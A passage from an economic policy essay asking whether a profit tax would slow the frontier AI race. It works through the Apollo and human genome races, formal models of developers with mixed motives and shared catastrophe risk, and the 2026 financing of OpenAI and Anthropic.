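This is stronger evidence of Kennedy's motive than his speeches, because he was arguing with his own staff about a budget, not trying to inspire the public. It also rules out scientific curiosity as his main reason. Webb still disagreed nine days later, when he replied in a letter (since published by NASA) that the objective was to lead in "all important aspects" of space.

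As with the bomb, the rival was not racing at the time. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* notes that in late 1962 the Soviets had not yet committed to a landing and did not believe the Americans were serious. Learning this might not have changed Kennedy's mind, because he cared about looking superior to the Soviet Union, which was ahead in other areas of space. An agreement with the Soviets might have changed it. He suggested a joint Moon mission to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ten days after announcing the American one, and raised it again at the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev was not interested, and the idea faded soon after Kennedy's death.

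The contractors had commercial reasons to go faster. McDonnell, which was building the two-man Gemini capsule, wanted to spend $25 million a month, and Webb allowed it $16 million. Boeing offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Saturn rocket, where NASA had planned for 3,900. Webb thought McDonnell wanted to find work for engineers it no longer needed on a fighter aircraft and to sell capsules to the Air Force. He resisted because crash programmes waste money. Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, added that they can also take longer because problems become harder to untangle.

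NASA nevertheless took shortcuts to meet Kennedy's deadline. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might slip to 1971. He cancelled the crewed flights of the early Saturn I rocket and cut the uncrewed tests of the Saturn V from six to three, of which NASA flew only two. Engineers had planned to test the parts of the rocket one after another, but Mueller had them test them all together in a single flight.

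This gamble succeeded, but the programme had already lost three astronauts in January 1967, when a fire broke out in the Apollo 1 capsule during a launch rehearsal. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, partly because that made the equipment simpler and lighter, so it is hard to say how much the deadline was to blame. The fire delayed the overall schedule by more than a year, but the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, was still the last component to be ready. Its designers had basic technical problems to solve, and according to NASA's historical analysis, more money would not have sped them up.

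Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Kennedy had begun to doubt the expense by September 1963. On another tape, released by the JFK Library (2011), he asks Webb why they should spend "that kind of dough" on the Moon and worries that the project looks like "a stunt" without a military use.

Congress cut NASA's funding well before anyone reached the Moon. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* reports that NASA's appropriations peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965 and fell in each of the next two years, as President Lyndon Johnson paid for social programmes and the war in Vietnam. Part of the fall would have happened anyway, because building rockets costs more than flying them. Apollo itself suffered little, but NASA had to postpone the programmes meant to follow it. Astronauts landed in July 1969, and the last crew left the Moon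 in December 1972. Once the United States had won the race, it no longer had its reason for going, and little public money was available for anything else.

A profit tax could have made McDonnell and Boeing less eager to hire more engineers. It would hardly have changed the date of the Moon landing, because the government set the deadline and was already holding the contractors back. Congress could have stopped the race because it provided the money.

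### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, with a target date of 2005. The American government paid for much of it, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for a large part of the rest. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that a new company, Celera Genomics, would do the job in three years and for less money. Celera planned to sell access to its data and to patent some genes. The scientists on the public project wanted the sequence to be free for everyone and wanted credit for it.

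Venter's announcement surprised the leaders of the public project, according to Time's *Racing To Map Our DNA*, and they spent that summer rethinking their schedule.

| When the public project set the date | Rough draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | None planned | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| Early 1999 | Spring 2000 | No change |
| What happened | June 2000 | Spring 2003 |

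Participants disagree about how much of this Celera caused. Francis Collins, who led the American part of the public project, told Time that scientists who used the data had said they did not need such high accuracy for many purposes. His colleague Mark Guyer admitted that the early release "would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement." Guyer had no reason to flatter a competitor, so his account of the 1998 change is convincing. The evidence about 1999 is weaker. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* reports that the leaders credited faster and more accurate sequencing, while some researchers credited the race, and both explanations could be right.

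The public project gained time by accepting lower quality at first. It had refused to release data until they were highly accurate, but now it promised a moderately precise draft. The draft was to cover 90% of the genome, according to Goodman's (1998) summary of the plan. Scientists could tolerate the gaps because the project kept working and filled most of them by 2003.

Celera's shortcut was whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which breaks all of the DNA into millions of pieces at once and uses computers to reassemble them. The public project first worked out where each large piece belonged, which was slower but made mistakes less likely. The project also put its data online within 24 hours, a policy the National Human Genome Research Institute restated when it announced the faster schedule. This left Celera with less to charge for but also gave it free material to work with.

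In March 2000, President Bill Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair said that human genome research should be available to everyone. Investors took this as a threat to gene patents, and shares in Celera and other biotechnology companies fell sharply. Clinton later clarified that companies could still patent discoveries with a specific commercial use, as Pihl-Carey reported for the trade publication BioWorld. Celera finished its draft three months after the Clinton-Blair statement. A policy that reduces the value of winning has little effect on a race when the competitors have already spent most of the money and are close to finishing.

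That June, Venter and Collins announced their drafts together at the White House. Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* called the arrangement an "uneasy truce." It let each side claim a share of the credit, so neither had to rush out a draft a few weeks before the other. Both men denied there had been a race. Venter argued that in a race, Celera's sister company would not have sold the public project many sequencing machines. The sales are weaker evidence than he suggested, because a company that equips both sides earns more when both hurry.

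The argument over quality continued after the truce. When the two groups published their drafts in February 2001, public scientists said that Venter's method had fallen short and that he had "relied heavily" on their data, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*. Venter replied that his paper would stand the test of time. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, had no doubt that Venter's entry had sped up the result considerably, but his journal had just published Celera's paper.

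Celera soon turned to developing drugs, which it saw as a better business, and Venter stepped down as its president in January 2002. The public project, which had never expected a profit, continued without a serious competitor and completed its finished sequence in the spring of 2003.

The genome race is the only one of the three that a profit tax might have slowed. Lower expected profits could have kept investors out of Celera, and the public project would then have had less reason to move up its 2005 completion date. By removing the public scientists' rival, the tax could have slowed them even though they sought no profit and paid no such tax. It would have had to be in force before 1998 and cover the right company, since a tax on profits from genome data alone would have missed those from selling sequencing machines.

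### Limits of the comparison

The atomic bomb and the Moon landing had a single customer, the American government, which needed no return on its money. Most frontier AI developers need investors or paying customers, and their sales help fund the next model. Their leaders may care as little about profit as Kennedy did, but they would still have to slow down if the money stopped. Celera is a closer match because it also needed outside money, but it is only one company, and it never faced the profit tax considered here.

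People remember these races because someone won them, and competitors who gave up early attract less attention, so the famous cases probably make races look harder to stop than they are. In 1942, Germany's government was fighting a world war and had strong reasons to want the atomic bomb, but it chose not to build one because of the time and resources the work would take. Heavy demands on time and resources can therefore deter even a racer who does not care about money, although a profit tax that lets developers deduct their spending would not increase those demands in the same way.

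The selection of cases can also mislead readers about how often rivals turn out to be imaginary. *Are you really in a race?* adds the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1961. It had four, and the United States had about 40. But the essay was a search for mistaken races, and an article on the same subject in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) cautions that some sprints for new weapons were not mistakes. AI companies release models every few months, so their leaders can see that their rivals are real, but they cannot easily see how fast those rivals would go if nobody were chasing them.

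The older races also had an endpoint that everyone recognised. Once astronauts had walked on the Moon, Congress could stop paying, and Venter and Collins could share a stage because each had a draft of the human genome. AI developers disagree on how to define AGI, and the first to announce it would still have to keep its customers and train its next model.

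## How a profit tax changes the choice of a developer who wants more than profit

Most frontier developers seem to want both money and something else, unlike Celera, which wanted profit, and its public rival, which did not. A profit tax reduces the profit from winning. Where developers can deduct their spending, it also reduces the cost of racing. These two effects can cancel out for a company that wants only profit, but not for one that also wants control, credit or a safer world, because the state cannot tax those.

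### A model of the choice

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. A developer decides how much effort to put into being first. More effort costs more but improves its chance of winning. Winning brings a profit, which the state taxes, and other benefits the developer values, which the state can't tax. The developer adds effort until the extra chance of winning from another dollar of spending is worth no more than what that dollar costs it after tax relief.

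In symbols, the developer chooses effort *x* to maximise

*p*(*x*)[(1 − *t*)*P* + *N*] − (1 − *dt*)*c*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is its chance of being first, *P* is the profit from winning, *t* is the tax rate, *c*(*x*) is the cost of the effort and *d* is the deductible share of that cost. *N* is the most the developer would pay to win if winning brought no money. Dividing the whole expression by (1 − *dt*) does not change which effort is best. It turns the problem into an untaxed race for a prize of

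[(1 − *t*)*P* + *N*] / (1 − *dt*)

This is the effective prize. The developer tries as hard as it would if there were no tax and the prize were this large.

Suppose *P* is 40, *N* is 60 and the tax rate is 50%. Without the tax, the prize is 100. If the developer can deduct nothing, it keeps 20 of the profit and all 60 of the value it places on winning for other reasons, so the effective prize is 80. If the whole prize of 100 were profit, it would fall to 50. If the developer can deduct everything, winning is still worth 80 after tax, but each dollar of effort costs it only 50 cents, so the effective prize rises to 160 and the tax makes the developer race harder.

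If two identical developers compete and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending, each does best by spending a quarter of its effective prize.

| Tax and deductible share | Effective prize, mixed motives | Spending by each | Effective prize, profit only | Spending by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| 50% tax, nothing deductible | 80 | 20 | 50 | 12.5 |
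| 50% tax, 0.4 deductible | 100 | 25 | 62.5 | 15.6 |
| 50% tax, all deductible | 160 | 40 | 100 | 25 |

Each developer has an even chance of winning in every row, so the extra spending under full deduction gains neither of them an advantage.

The tax has no effect when the deductible share equals *P*/(*P* + *N*), which is profit's share of the untaxed prize (0.4 in the example). The tax speeds developers up if they can deduct more than that and slows them down if they can deduct less. The tax rate does not appear in the formula, so a higher rate makes the effect larger without changing its direction. At a 75% rate, the effective prize would be 70 with no deduction and 280 with full deduction.

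A government that wanted to slow the race would therefore need to know how much developers care about things other than profit, and the evidence on that is poor. It could avoid this problem by not letting a company deduct the cost of training its next model, because the effective prize would then fall for every developer that wanted any profit. The company could still deduct the cost of serving its customers. The law could also keep the deduction for safety research, though officials would have to distinguish that from research that makes models more capable.

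### Why a rent tax does not discourage a profit-seeker

The economist E. Cary Brown showed in 1948 that a tax on profits need not discourage investment if companies can deduct all their costs immediately and the state pays its share of any loss. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* gives the algebra for a company that can deduct a share *f* of its investment. Suppose the company spends $100 and receives $110 a year later. With a 50% tax and full deduction, the investment costs $50 after tax and brings in $55. The return is 10% with or without the tax, so any project worth funding before the tax is still worth funding.

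*Government as Investor* (Morrow, 2017) compares the state in this situation to an investment partner that contributes a share of the capital and takes the same share of gains and losses. A developer with a mission gets an unusually good deal, because the state pays half the costs and takes half the profits but leaves the developer all of the control and credit.

The state can lose money on the deal. In the full-deduction row of the table, the two developers with mixed motives spend 80 between them. The state pays 40 of that but collects only 20 in tax on the winner's profit of 40. When both developers want only profit, the state pays 25 and collects 50.

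### Losses that nobody refunds

Governments rarely refund a company's losses in cash, so a developer that loses the race may never be able to use its deductions. This makes the tax less generous, but developers with mixed motives still spend more than they would with no tax. In the two-developer example, if only the winner can deduct its spending, each such developer spends 32, compared with 40 with full refunds and 25 with no tax. Because only the winner gets the tax relief, each developer has another reason to win.

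Under the same rule, each profit-seeker cuts its spending from 25 to 20. In this example, the tax speeds up the race only if non-financial value makes up more than a quarter of the prize. Alphabet is closer to the case with full refunds, because it can deduct Google DeepMind's costs from its advertising profits whether or not DeepMind wins.

The Centre for Independent Studies (2025), an Australian think tank, criticised a proposal for a tax of Brown's kind in Australia. It doubts that companies would trust the state to pay the refunds, and that officials could separate rents from entrepreneurs' returns on their ideas and effort. Both problems would lower the deductible share in practice. If investors put the chance of a refund at 60%, they will treat a share of 1 as roughly 0.6. A founder who works for years on a small salary also bears a cost that can't be deducted because it never appears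 in the accounts. These problems are weaknesses in a tax meant to leave investment unchanged, but they make the tax more likely to slow a race.

### How much money matters to the developer

In the model, a dollar of profit matters as much to the developer as a dollar of cost, and its other motives are measured in dollars. Someone who is already very rich may care less about money. If the developer in the example cared half as much about each dollar, it would pay up to 120 for the non-financial benefits of winning instead of 60. A 50% tax with no deduction would then reduce the effective prize by only an eighth, from 160 to 140. If the developer could deduct all its costs, the effective prize would rise to 280. The tax would speed up the race whenever developers could deduct more than a quarter of their costs.

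The model also sets no limit on how much the developer can spend. But a developer that wants to spend 40 and can raise only 20 will still spend the full 20 if a tax makes the prize somewhat smaller. Its spending then depends more on its cash than on its incentives. If the state immediately paid half of the bill, the same 20 would cover spending of 40. If the state taxed the developer's existing sales and allowed no deduction, the developer would have less to spend, however much it wanted to win.

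### Profit as a means to the mission

Some people want profit mainly to pay for something else. Musk, for example, may have wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. In the model, money intended for a good cause belongs in *P*, because the state taxes it like any other profit. If a founder would spend every dollar on the cause and each dollar did equal good, a tax that halved the profit would halve the good it could do. Spending on the race would also use up money that could have gone to the cause. This founder would therefore respond to the tax exactly as a profit-seeker would.

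The answer is different for a founder who needs a fixed sum. To have $80 billion left after a 50% tax, the founder has to earn $160 billion, and might work harder to reach it. If $160 billion were out of reach, the founder might give up on the city and lose interest in the money.

A developer may also need profit to keep what it has won. Suppose the winner in the example must spend 30 of its 40 profit on the next model, or a rival will overtake it and it will lose the whole non-financial value of 60. Without a tax, winning is worth 70, which is the 10 of profit left over plus the 60. A 50% tax with no deduction for that spending leaves the winner only 20, which is too little to keep its lead. The prize therefore falls from 70 to 20, a much larger drop than the fall from 100 to 80 in the original example.

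But if the winner can deduct the cost of the next model immediately, it can spend all 40 on training and owe no tax. The tax then falls on profit that the winner saves or pays out to shareholders, which encourages it to put the money back into the race.

### A company that needs a minimum profit

In the late 1950s the economist William Baumol proposed that large companies try to sell as much as they can while earning an acceptable minimum profit. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traces the idea to an exchange of letters. Baumol had argued that managers care more about sales than about profit, and John Kenneth Galbraith pointed out that Baumol went back to profit when he explained investment. Baumol replied that sales and profit could not both come first, and settled on treating profit as a required minimum.

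His reasons were that falling sales drive away customers, retailers and lenders, and that managers' pay and responsibilities depend more on a company's size than on its profit. A frontier developer might maximise the capability of its models instead of its sales.

Suppose a developer earns 100 a year before it pays for research. It wants to spend as much as possible on research, but it must leave its investors 20 after tax. The table shows how much it can spend.

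| Tax | Research spending |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| 50% profit tax, research not deductible | 30 |
| 50% profit tax, research deductible | 60 |
| 50% rent tax that exempts the 20 investors need | 80 |

This developer slows down under full deduction, although the developer with mixed motives in the earlier model sped up. It now has to earn 40 before tax to leave its investors 20 after tax, and the additional 20 comes out of research. A rent tax does not slow it, because it never earns more than the exempt amount. An ordinary profit tax with full deduction also would not slow a developer whose investors needed no profit, since it could spend all 100 on research and owe nothing.

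Textbooks draw a related prediction from Baumol's theory. When the state charges a fixed sum, a company that maximises profit does not change its output, because its most profitable output stays the same, but a company that maximises sales has to cut output to get back to its minimum profit. Gan, Yao and Li (2009), in *An Increase in Per Unit Cost*, studied a tax on each unit sold, which resembles the proposed taxes on AI tokens. They found that either kind of company could make the larger cut, depending on the minimum profit. In one example the profit-maximiser cut output by 4 units and the sales-maximiser by just under 1, but with a higher minimum profit the sales-maximiser cut more.

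The evidence that real companies behave like Baumol's is mixed. In 1967 Marshall Hall tested the theory on 99 large American corporations and found no sign that those earning more than their minimum profit went on to increase their sales. Gan, Yao and Li cite other research that found sales-maximising more common in companies run by managers than in those run by owners. Founders control many frontier developers, so Baumol's point about managers' pay applies less to those companies. His minimum profit is still relevant, because even a founder who cares only about the mission has to keep outside investors satisfied.

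In 1962 Baumol revised the theory so that companies maximise the growth of their sales, with profit as a means of paying for that growth. This version more closely fits a developer that uses the income from one model to train the next. Such a developer would want more than the minimum profit if that let it grow faster, and a tax on the profit it kept for later growth would slow its growth.

### Measured effects of taxes on innovation

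The most thorough historical evidence on taxes and invention comes from *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, in which Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues combined state tax rates with records of everyone who had patented an invention in the United States since 1920. When the share of corporate income kept after tax rose by 1%, innovation in a state rose by 1.3% to 2.8%. For personal income, the increase was 0.8% to 1.8%.

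If a state raises its corporate tax from 7% to 8.5%, companies keep 91.5% of their profit instead of 93%, a fall of 1.6%. These elasticities imply that innovation in the state would fall by about 2% to 4.5%. Akcigit and colleagues also found that corporate taxes particularly affected inventors who worked for companies. Higher taxes reduced the number of inventions but not their average quality.

The same elasticities would imply that a new tax taking half of a developer's remaining profit would cut innovation by 59% to 86%. That estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates from modest differences between states to a tax many times larger. Part of the measured effect also came from people and companies moving. A laboratory's move from New York to New Jersey, for example, reduces innovation in New York but not in the country as a whole. According to a brief published by the Cato Institute,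 the results may mix such moves, and decisions to enter or leave the profession, with changes in how hard inventors work.

A federal tax would be harder to escape than a state tax, but not impossible to escape. Microeconomic Insights' *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* cites earlier research showing that top tax rates strongly influence where the most productive inventors in rich countries choose to live.

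The type of tax matters too. The study covers ordinary income taxes, so its elasticities say little about the effect of a rent tax.

The results still count somewhat against the prediction that a tax with generous deductions speeds up innovation. For much of the century, American law let companies deduct most research spending immediately, and many inventors presumably wanted recognition as well as money. Yet higher taxes were associated with less innovation. But the typical inventor probably cared less about being first than the founders of OpenAI or Anthropic do, and most were not trying to stop a rival from endangering the world.

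### Taxing a race that could end in disaster

Fear of a rival's AI is one form that the non-financial value *N* can take. Tan's model of that fear has no profit tax, but one is easy to add. Suppose that deployment costs 10, the developer thinks its AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, and the saviour premium, the value of keeping a riskier rival from deploying first, is 5. With no tax, the developer deploys first if the prize is worth more than 5.6. A 50% tax with no deduction raises that threshold to 11.1. If the developer can deduct the cost of deployment, that cost falls to 5 after tax. The premium alone covers it, so the developer deploys first however small the prize is.

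One of Tan's proposals is to share the prize with the loser. When both developers seem equally safe, sharing a quarter of the prize discourages early deployment as much as a 50% tax with no deduction, because the winner gives up a quarter and the loser gains the same amount. A government could do this by paying some of the revenue from a profit tax to the developers that came second, though voters might not like it. Neither sharing nor the tax would reduce the saviour premium.

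Whether a non-financial motive weakens the tax depends on whether the developer has to win to get what it values. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose profits grow as they advance their technology, while each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. If its rival will stop too, a company is willing to stop once going further would raise its profit by a percentage no greater than the risk of disaster. A tax that takes half of all profit doesn't change that percentage, so it doesn't change when the company stops. This result assumes the company has no research costs to deduct.

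Now suppose the company also values something it would keep even if it didn't win, as long as no disaster happened, such as its founders' lives. If this is worth 60 a year and profit is 40, the total is 100, and another year of development that raises profit by 4 increases the total by 4%. A 50% profit tax reduces the total to 80 and the gain to 2, which is an increase of 2.5%. If the yearly risk of disaster is 3%, the company continues without the tax and stops with it. The tax therefore makes caution relatively more attractive to a developer that mainly wants the world to survive, whoever wins.

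Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. They share the risk of a catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize, and each also has some value that it keeps whether or not it wins. Gan chose the settings so that, when the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, the laboratories spend 50% of their computing power on this research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When the prize makes up a quarter of the total, research falls to 8% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

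To achieve this, the tax would have to take two-thirds of the winner's prize and leave the rest of the industry's value untaxed. An excess-profits tax with a high threshold might come close. A tax at the same rate on everything the laboratories own would not work, because the prize would still make up the same share of what was left.

Non-financial motives would limit the effect of even that tax. If 60% of the winner's prize were non-financial, a tax that took all of the money would reduce the prize only to 37.5% of the industry's total value. In Gan's model, the laboratories would then use between 11% and 50% of their computing power for capability research. If the whole prize were money, the same tax would reduce that share to 0.33%. These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check, such as the 75% risk, but the difference between the two cases would remain large under many other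 assumptions.

A slower race is not always safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the number of companies grows but the industry's total resources don't, the companies spend more on speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if one of them reaches AGI. When there are enough companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company "whether they're in the market or not," so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

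Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model. It also makes AGI safer if there are few enough companies for AGI to be worthwhile to them, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. With more companies than that, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A profit tax that took money from a few large developers could therefore make AGI later but more dangerous, while the same tax on many developers could make it later and safer.

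Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that other policies, such as mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments to go slowly, and a cautious public developer, can help in some circumstances. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A profit tax with full refunds would provide such support, but it would not limit the number of competitors, and developers with strong non-financial motives could spend the refunds on developing faster.

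## Investors' required returns and the supply of money

A developer that doesn't care about profit still has to pay for chips and staff, and investors who can supply billions of dollars usually want a return. A profit tax could therefore slow the developer by making investors less willing to fund it, even if its leaders wanted to win as much as before.

### How OpenAI came to need investors

When Altman and Brockman started OpenAI in 2015, they planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless compared with Google's spending, so they announced $1 billion in commitments, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million in donations from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

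Microsoft, a supplier, offered OpenAI a discount of $50 million, more than everything Musk gave. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that in September 2016 it offered $60 million of computing for $10 million, to speed up AI development on its own cloud and software.

By September 2017 the founders disagreed about how much donors would provide. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. OpenAI expected to need $10 billion eventually. In the diary pages that OpenAI published, Brockman wrote that Musk said donors who saw that figure would "run to the hills." But Brockman also wrote in the same entry that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster."

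In January 2018 the founders considered raising the $10 billion by selling a digital currency to the public. Musk agreed, then withdrew his support because he thought the sale would destroy OpenAI's credibility. On 31 January, the day Musk wrote that OpenAI was headed for certain failure against Google, Brockman told him that potential funders had expressed "appetite for donations" and "very large appetite for investments".

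Brockman preferred a for-profit company, so he had a reason to stress the difference, but OpenAI's later fundraising supports his point. In March 2026 investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in a single round, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That is about 900 times what the nonprofit had raised in donations.

By late March 2018 Altman was considering letting four or five large companies invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. Even with that cap, an investor who needed to triple its money on average would invest if the chance of a 50-fold return was at least 6%. Zilis told Musk that the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons," so some of them may have accepted less than a threefold average return.

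That December Musk wrote that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Both could have been right, because OpenAI could pay for its own plans but could not match Google. The goal of matching Google made the required sum so large.

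### Money raised by late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives a valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, including shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. The new shareholders therefore bought only about 5% of the company. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

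Anthropic did not seem short of money before the sale. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. But the unspent money also reassured suppliers that Anthropic could pay its future bills.

Most of the headline losses that make the company look much weaker came from accounting charges. Revaluing its convertible notes caused most of the first-half net loss, which *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts at $80.7 billion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in 2025 to an accounting charge.

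Operating results, which leave out the revaluation of the notes, are a better guide. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company would have made a profit in the third quarter without $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

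Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that would be about $45 billion a year. Its revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $68 billion a year, which also has to cover staff and other costs. Anthropic is relying on fast growth or investors to meet these commitments comfortably.

OpenAI depends on investors more immediately. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its last quarter. In September, OpenAI told investors that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month earlier. On these figures, it spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments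 at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest recent sale of shares | $122 billion (March 2026) | $81.3 billion (November 2026) |
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion (sought) | About $1.5 trillion (at the offer price) |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Public share offering | Expected in the first half of 2027 | Completed |

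In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed too little interest, so it lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by early November, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not finished raising the money by 1 December. The full $20 billion would cover about four and a half months of OpenAI's losses at their latest rate.

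Altman had already called it an "ill-advised moment to go public," as Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's share sale. The companies compete for the same investors as well as for customers. A tax on both would make them less attractive compared with other industries, but it would not make either a worse investment than the other.

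### What the companies tell investors about the mission

In March 2019 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's first investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit." They signed agreements that put the company's duty to its Charter first, even if that cost them their whole stake. OpenAI wrote in a draft announcement that it would avoid a race by merging with a developer that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. In 2022 Altman told Musk that the structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety."

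As written, these terms were harsher than most taxes, yet they did not deter investors. Altman wrote in the same 2019 email that potential investors in the next round seemed to like the structure and that OpenAI was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. Microsoft invested and later projected a return of $92 billion. Investors probably thought the board was unlikely ever to use these powers. They could not dismiss a tax so easily, because it would apply whenever the company made a profit.

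Anthropic makes a weaker promise than putting its mission first. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reminds investors that the company must balance their returns against its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

The filing also warns that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic downplays both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. He also reads the filing as a message to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve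 its own AI. An investor who believes this has a financial reason to oppose a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose. There was little sign of such a discount in November, when Anthropic set its price above the planned range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, even as American share indexes hit seven-month lows. Nobody can observe what shares in an otherwise identical company without the public purpose would have fetched, but buyers who wanted a return were willing to fund a company that had warned them it might put other goals ahead of that return.

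### A limit on what a developer can raise

The following formula and its numbers are an illustration. Suppose a developer sells a share *s* of itself to investors, who think it has a probability *q* of succeeding. If it succeeds, it will be worth *V* before the added tax, which takes a fraction *t* of that value. If it fails, it will be worth nothing. Investors can then expect to receive *s* × *q* × (1 − *t*) × *V* on average. If they require *R* dollars back on average for each dollar they put in, the most the developer can raise is

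*s* × *q* × (1 − *t*) × *V* / *R*

Suppose a developer sells half of itself, has a 20% chance of success and would be worth $3 trillion if it succeeds. Investors want three times their money on average, which is roughly a 15% annual return over eight years. Without the added tax, the developer can raise $100 billion. A tax that takes 40% of the value reduces the amount it can raise by selling half to $60 billion. It can still raise $100 billion, but it has to sell 83% of itself.

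If votes go with shares, the tax leaves founders with less control. Founders who would have kept half of the votes are left with 17%, and investors who want profits can overrule them. A founder who cares more about control than money might then prefer to raise less and go more slowly. If the founder accepts the money anyway, the tax may give control to people who care more about profit, which would make the company more sensitive to the tax in future.

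Anthropic's Class F share and the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors may prevent this at the two leading developers. Existing shareholders would lose part of their claim on profits but little control, unless new investors demanded votes.

Both companies are also far from selling half their equity. If Anthropic's valuation had been 40% lower, it could have raised the same $81.3 billion by selling about 9% of the company instead of 5%. OpenAI's target of $20 billion is only 1.6% of the valuation it seeks. It has enough shares to sell but is having trouble finding buyers at that price. A tax would lower the price, but a determined developer could accept the lower price.

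The formula also treats each developer separately. A developer that raises less than its rivals will probably fall behind and be less likely to succeed. If the tax reduces everyone's funding equally, each developer's chance of winning may stay the same while all of them buy less computing power. OpenAI needed billions in 2018 because Google could spend billions, and would have needed less if Google had spent less.

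### Money that a profit tax would affect less

Some investors gain from a developer's success in ways that are not counted in its profits. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by the share-trading platform Augment, lists Amazon, Google and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among Anthropic's backers. It puts Amazon's commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones. Anthropic's own filing confirms that "strategic business partners" hold most of its non-voting shares.

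Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's services. If the cloud company earns a 40% margin on those sales and would not have made them otherwise, it gets $4 billion back at once and has only $6 billion at risk. To triple that $6 billion, it needs $18 billion from its shares, which is 1.8 times the original investment instead of three times. With *R* at 1.8, the developer in the illustration can raise the full $100 billion despite the 40% tax.

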